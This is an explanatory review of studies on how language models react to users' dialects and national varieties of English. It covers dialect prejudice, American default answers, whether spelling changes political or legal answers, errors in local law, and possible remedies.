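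The test covered 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-4's top five included "intelligent" and "brilliant". Training on human feedback seemed to improve models' explicit descriptions of African Americans without clearly changing the associations with the dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English couldn't explain the stereotypes.

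An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes hypothetical trials in which the defendant's words were the only evidence. The models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when those words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard American English. For defendants who had committed murder, the models chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard American English.

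Newer models show the same kind of bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on 260 sentences, each written in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Each adjective's score was its log-probability after the dialect sentence minus its log-probability after the standard American one. All ten models associated African American English and Pidgin with more negative adjectives, and Pidgin had the worst scores overall.

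The models preferred tenants who used Nigerian Standard English to those who used standard American English, but they judged users of Nigerian Standard English more harshly as the relationship became more personal. Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English come from the same country, so the country alone can't explain how a model reacts to each. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them. Models asked for Nigerian English sometimes produce a caricature, so real Nigerian writing might get a different reaction.

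The size of the bias also depends on the test. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets in African American and standard American English, either one at a time or in pairs, and found more bias when the tweets were paired. A chatbot normally receives one user's text at a time, which is closer to rating tweets one at a time.

Dialect can also affect recommendations. In *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) gave six models lists of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They asked in Southern American English, Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English. When asked in Indian English rather than Southern American English, Llama 3.1 70B recommended an average of 3.78 more Indian restaurants, and Mistral Small 3.1 recommended 3.08 more.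 Llama recommended 5.9 more when asked in the mixture than in Southern American English.

The largest model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, showed no significant difference between dialects. Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that models with stronger reasoning may be better at identifying questions that have the same meaning but different wording. That would reduce stereotyping, but such a model might also fail to use dialect as a helpful clue to the user's country.

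The Llama and Mistral results may reflect an association between Indian English and a taste for Indian food, rather than an assumption that the user was in India. A speaker of Indian English in Chicago might welcome the restaurants but would have no use for Indian tax rules. These studies all show that a user's variety of English can change what a model infers about the user, but none of them tested which country's laws the model would apply.

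### Whether British wording changes the answer

In principle, "labour" is a strong sign that the writer isn't American, but Nielsen and colleagues found that T5 made poor use of such clues.

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing British wording on political questions. It starts with the question "What color is a football?" An American football is brown, but someone who writes "colour" probably means a black and white one. Jin, Heil and colleagues collected 1,650 questions that have different answers in Britain and the United States. Half were opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA, Durmus and colleagues' set of survey questions, including 409 on politics. The other half were factual, such as "What is the national flag?"

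Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 work American or British words into each question, then swapped those words for their counterparts from a list of 203 pairs. Seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, answered both versions. The similarity between the two answers averaged 0.83 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the difference was statistically significant for every model.

The study shows that the answers differed, but not that British wording made them more British. If a model gave the American flag for one version and the French flag for the other, that would also count as a difference. The statistical test compared the similarity scores with a fixed threshold, not with the similarity of two answers to the same question. Chatbots often vary their answers to a repeated question, so some of the difference may be random. The word pairs also include "metro" and "tube", and "tube" suggests London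 much more strongly than "colour" does.

The scoring instructions allowed for changes of country. In one of their examples, "Universal healthcare, accessible to all residents" and an answer that names the NHS score only 2 out of 5 for similarity, whereas "I love wearing hats" and "I quite fancy wearing hats" score 5. Anyone who still has the answers could therefore sort them by country and check whether British wording made the models more likely to mention British institutions.

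Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether a user's earlier conversation affects a model's later answers. They took 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots and added an unrelated question to the end of each. The added questions included 132 factual ones on subjects that divide Americans, such as whether bans on assault weapons reduce mass shootings. They measured the probability that Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B would answer "yes" or "no".

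The answers varied with the user's age, religion, region of birth and region of residence. For example, older users were more likely to get the answer an American conservative would prefer. A user's age or region should make no difference to whether a policy reduces shootings, so differences in local law could not justify this change in political content.

Spelling may have played no part in it. Some users probably mentioned where they lived, and many of the conversations were about the users' values or a controversial subject. The regions are also too broad to compare national varieties of English, since "Americas" groups Canadians with Americans and "Europe" groups Britons with Germans.

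### Crossing spelling with a named country

A two-by-two test could separate the effect of spelling from the effect of country. Researchers would write each question in American and British spelling, and add either "I live in the United States" or "I live in Britain". As a baseline, they would also ask the question in each spelling without naming a country. The table gives invented results for a question about labour law, assuming that spelling affects the answer only as a clue to the user's country. Each figure is the percentage of answers that apply British law.

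| Country in the prompt | American spelling | British spelling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 55 |
| "I live in the United States" | 0 | 0 |
| "I live in Britain" | 95 | 95 |

Spelling matters in the first row because it is the only clue, but it adds no information once the user names a country. If American spelling lowered the figure in the last row from 95% to 80%, the model would be giving too much weight to spelling and too little to what the user said.

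To find out whether spelling has political associations of its own, researchers would also ask models for opinions, such as whether unions should have more power. They would keep the country the same and compare the answers to different spellings. If a model favoured unions more when a user in Britain wrote "labour" than when the same user wrote "labor", the country couldn't be the reason. The cause might be the name of the Labour Party, so the test would also need words such as "defence" and "programme".

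*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) came close to this design. It compared users who said they were Singaporean with users who wrote in Singlish, but it included no users who did both and did not record which country the answers assumed.

A good version of the test would change only spelling, because words like "tube" and "solicitor" refer to things specific to certain countries. It would also repeat each question unchanged many times to measure how much the answers vary by chance. It should include countries other than Britain, because a test that checked only for American answers would count it as a success if the model answered a New Zealander with British law.

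### Naming the country

Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the LocQA test with the place named in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?", so the models did not have to infer it. Across the 32 models, the more accurate ones tended to give the American answer in a larger share of their errors (r = 0.49). The correlation was stronger among models that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly (r = 0.64).

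They conclude that the American default persists as other errors disappear. But American answers can make up a larger share of a model's errors even as they become less frequent. Suppose one model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong and gives the American answer to 20% of those, or six. A better model gets only ten wrong and gives the American answer to 40% of those, or four. Their result also combines 12 languages, so it doesn't show how often a New Zealander who names New Zealand still gets an American answer.

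Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how much naming a country helps a model give local answers. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. Asking in Japanese was not enough to get the local answer.

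The explicit-implicit localization gap is a model's accuracy on English questions that begin "I live in" and name a country, minus its accuracy on the same questions in that country's language with no country named. Each question had an American answer and a local one. Across Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, the gap was usually more than 10 percentage points, and it reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. For Llama 3.1, the gap averaged 37 points in the 8B version and 20 in the 70B version.

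*The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that asking in a local language generally improved access to local knowledge, though models' weaker general ability in that language often hid the benefit. The study covered 13 places and about 80 models, and compared questions about local culture with questions that have the same answer everywhere. A switch from "color" to "colour" is a much weaker clue than a switch from English to Turkish, so if changing the whole language often fails to bring out the local answer, British spelling may well fail too. But models have less trouble with British English than with Bengali, so British spelling might bring some of the benefit without much of the loss. The study didn't compare British and American spelling, though the same method would work.

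A single local word can affect the answer almost as much as naming the country. When Veselovsky and colleagues put the name of a local dish, currency, city or cultural object before the question, the gap became much smaller in every model and language. "Council tax" or "HMRC" should therefore identify a British user better than any spelling. But some institutional words are ambiguous. "Medicare" is a public health insurance scheme in both Australia and the United States, and Canadians use the word for their own system.

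Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts. When the prompt named a country, each model's stories became more alike, and another model judged them more stereotyped. The opinions models express can also change, as they did when Transformer Lab asked models to answer as a Canadian or an American. When Nayeem and Rafiei told models to use British English, the models still wrote many answers in American phrasing.

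### What models know about local law

A model can apply the right country's law and still get that law wrong. In *Place Matters*, researchers took 100 problems from an online legal advice forum and removed terms that gave away the place, such as "DMV". They then told three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. Each model had to answer the question, cite a law and summarize it, and two lawyers compared the summaries with the text of the law. The table shows the percentage of answers with an error.

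| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 45 | 55 | 61 |
| Major errors only | 24 | 37 | 46 |
| All errors: housing | 55 | 61 | 79 |
| All errors: crime and traffic | 41 | 55 | 68 |
| All errors: family | 43 | 55 | 56 |
| All errors: employment | 43 | 48 | 41 |

The study calls these errors hallucinations, but only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that didn't exist. Usually the law was real, and the model cited a nonexistent section or misstated what the law said. Citing the wrong subsection could count as a minor error even if the summary was right. The lawyers didn't grade the advice itself, so a tenant in Sydney might sometimes have got sound advice with a false citation.

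The models' errors for Sydney were concentrated in state law. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and were wrong every time. They cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia, 33 times and were wrong 39% of the time. On employment, they did slightly better for Sydney than for Los Angeles. The researchers suggest that models know less about smaller jurisdictions because people write less about them online. If so, models should do even worse on the tenancy laws of Tasmania or Prince Edward Island.

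Two other things may have contributed to the gap between the cities. The problems came from a forum whose users are mostly American, so they may suit American law better. California also keeps much of its law in a few large codes, so the models had fewer laws to choose from for Los Angeles, where they cited 37 different laws, than for London, where they cited 78. Current models are much more capable and probably make fewer of these errors, but they could still do worse for Sydney than for Los Angeles.

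### Remedies and their costs

A chatbot that doesn't know where the user lives can ask. In tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt named no country. Declining is reasonable when the question is which name is common "here". Asking for the country may not be enough. A tenant in Sydney needs the law of New South Wales, and a tenant in Glasgow needs Scottish law, so to be useful, the chatbot has to ask for a state, province or city. That question is more personal, and the answer gives the company more data to protect.

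A label stating which place an answer covers can show the user that the answer is for the wrong country. It can't reveal errors like those in *Place Matters*, where the models had the right place but misreported its law. A heading such as "Tenancy law in New South Wales" could make a false summary more convincing. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the model the same question several times. The researchers asked about each problem ten times and found that the more often the most common response recurred, the less likely it was to contain an error (a rank correlation of −0.89). Generating ten answers costs about ten times as much as generating one, which may be worthwhile for a question about eviction but not for a recipe request.

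A company can also pass the user's location to the model without asking. It is hard to make the location affect only the answers it should. A tax deadline depends on where the user lives, but the effect of a gun law on shootings doesn't. Kearney and colleagues found that answers to questions of the second kind already vary with the user's region. Developers could test for this by changing the location and checking which answers change.

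Veselovsky and colleagues used a method called steering. They recorded a model's internal activity on prompts with and without a country, took the average difference, and added it to the activity on new prompts. This made the answers more local, and less stereotyped than answers to prompts that named the country. Only developers can use steering, because it requires access to the model's internals. Veselovsky and colleagues tested it on languages other than English, and it might be harder to separate New Zealand from Australia within English.

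Web search is the only one of these remedies that can supply the text of a local law, but it works only if it finds local pages. *On the Effects of Regional Spelling Conventions in Retrieval Models* (2023) examined MS MARCO, a collection of documents used to train and test search systems. Of the documents that used only American or only British forms, 78% were American. Simple search systems match words literally, so a query with "labor" can miss a page that has "labour". If a chatbot turns a British user's question into an American-spelled query, it could miss the best pages. This may be one reason search made American framing more common for some models in *WildSEEK*.

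Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok use Canadian journalism. Without search, the models showed some knowledge of 74% of the Canadian news stories from their training period, and 92% of those responses gave no source. With search on, in a test of 140 articles, 52% of responses linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text.

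Nearly half of the responses about Canadian news had no link to a Canadian site. They may still be accurate, since an American or British newspaper can report accurately on Ottawa. The audit measured whether the models credited publishers, not whether their answers applied American assumptions to Canadian politics. But a foreign report is more likely to explain Canadian events in terms its own readers know, and users can't allow for that unless they know the source. The models named the outlet 74% to 97% of the time when the researchers asked them to. A developer could include that request in every conversation by adding one line to the system prompt.
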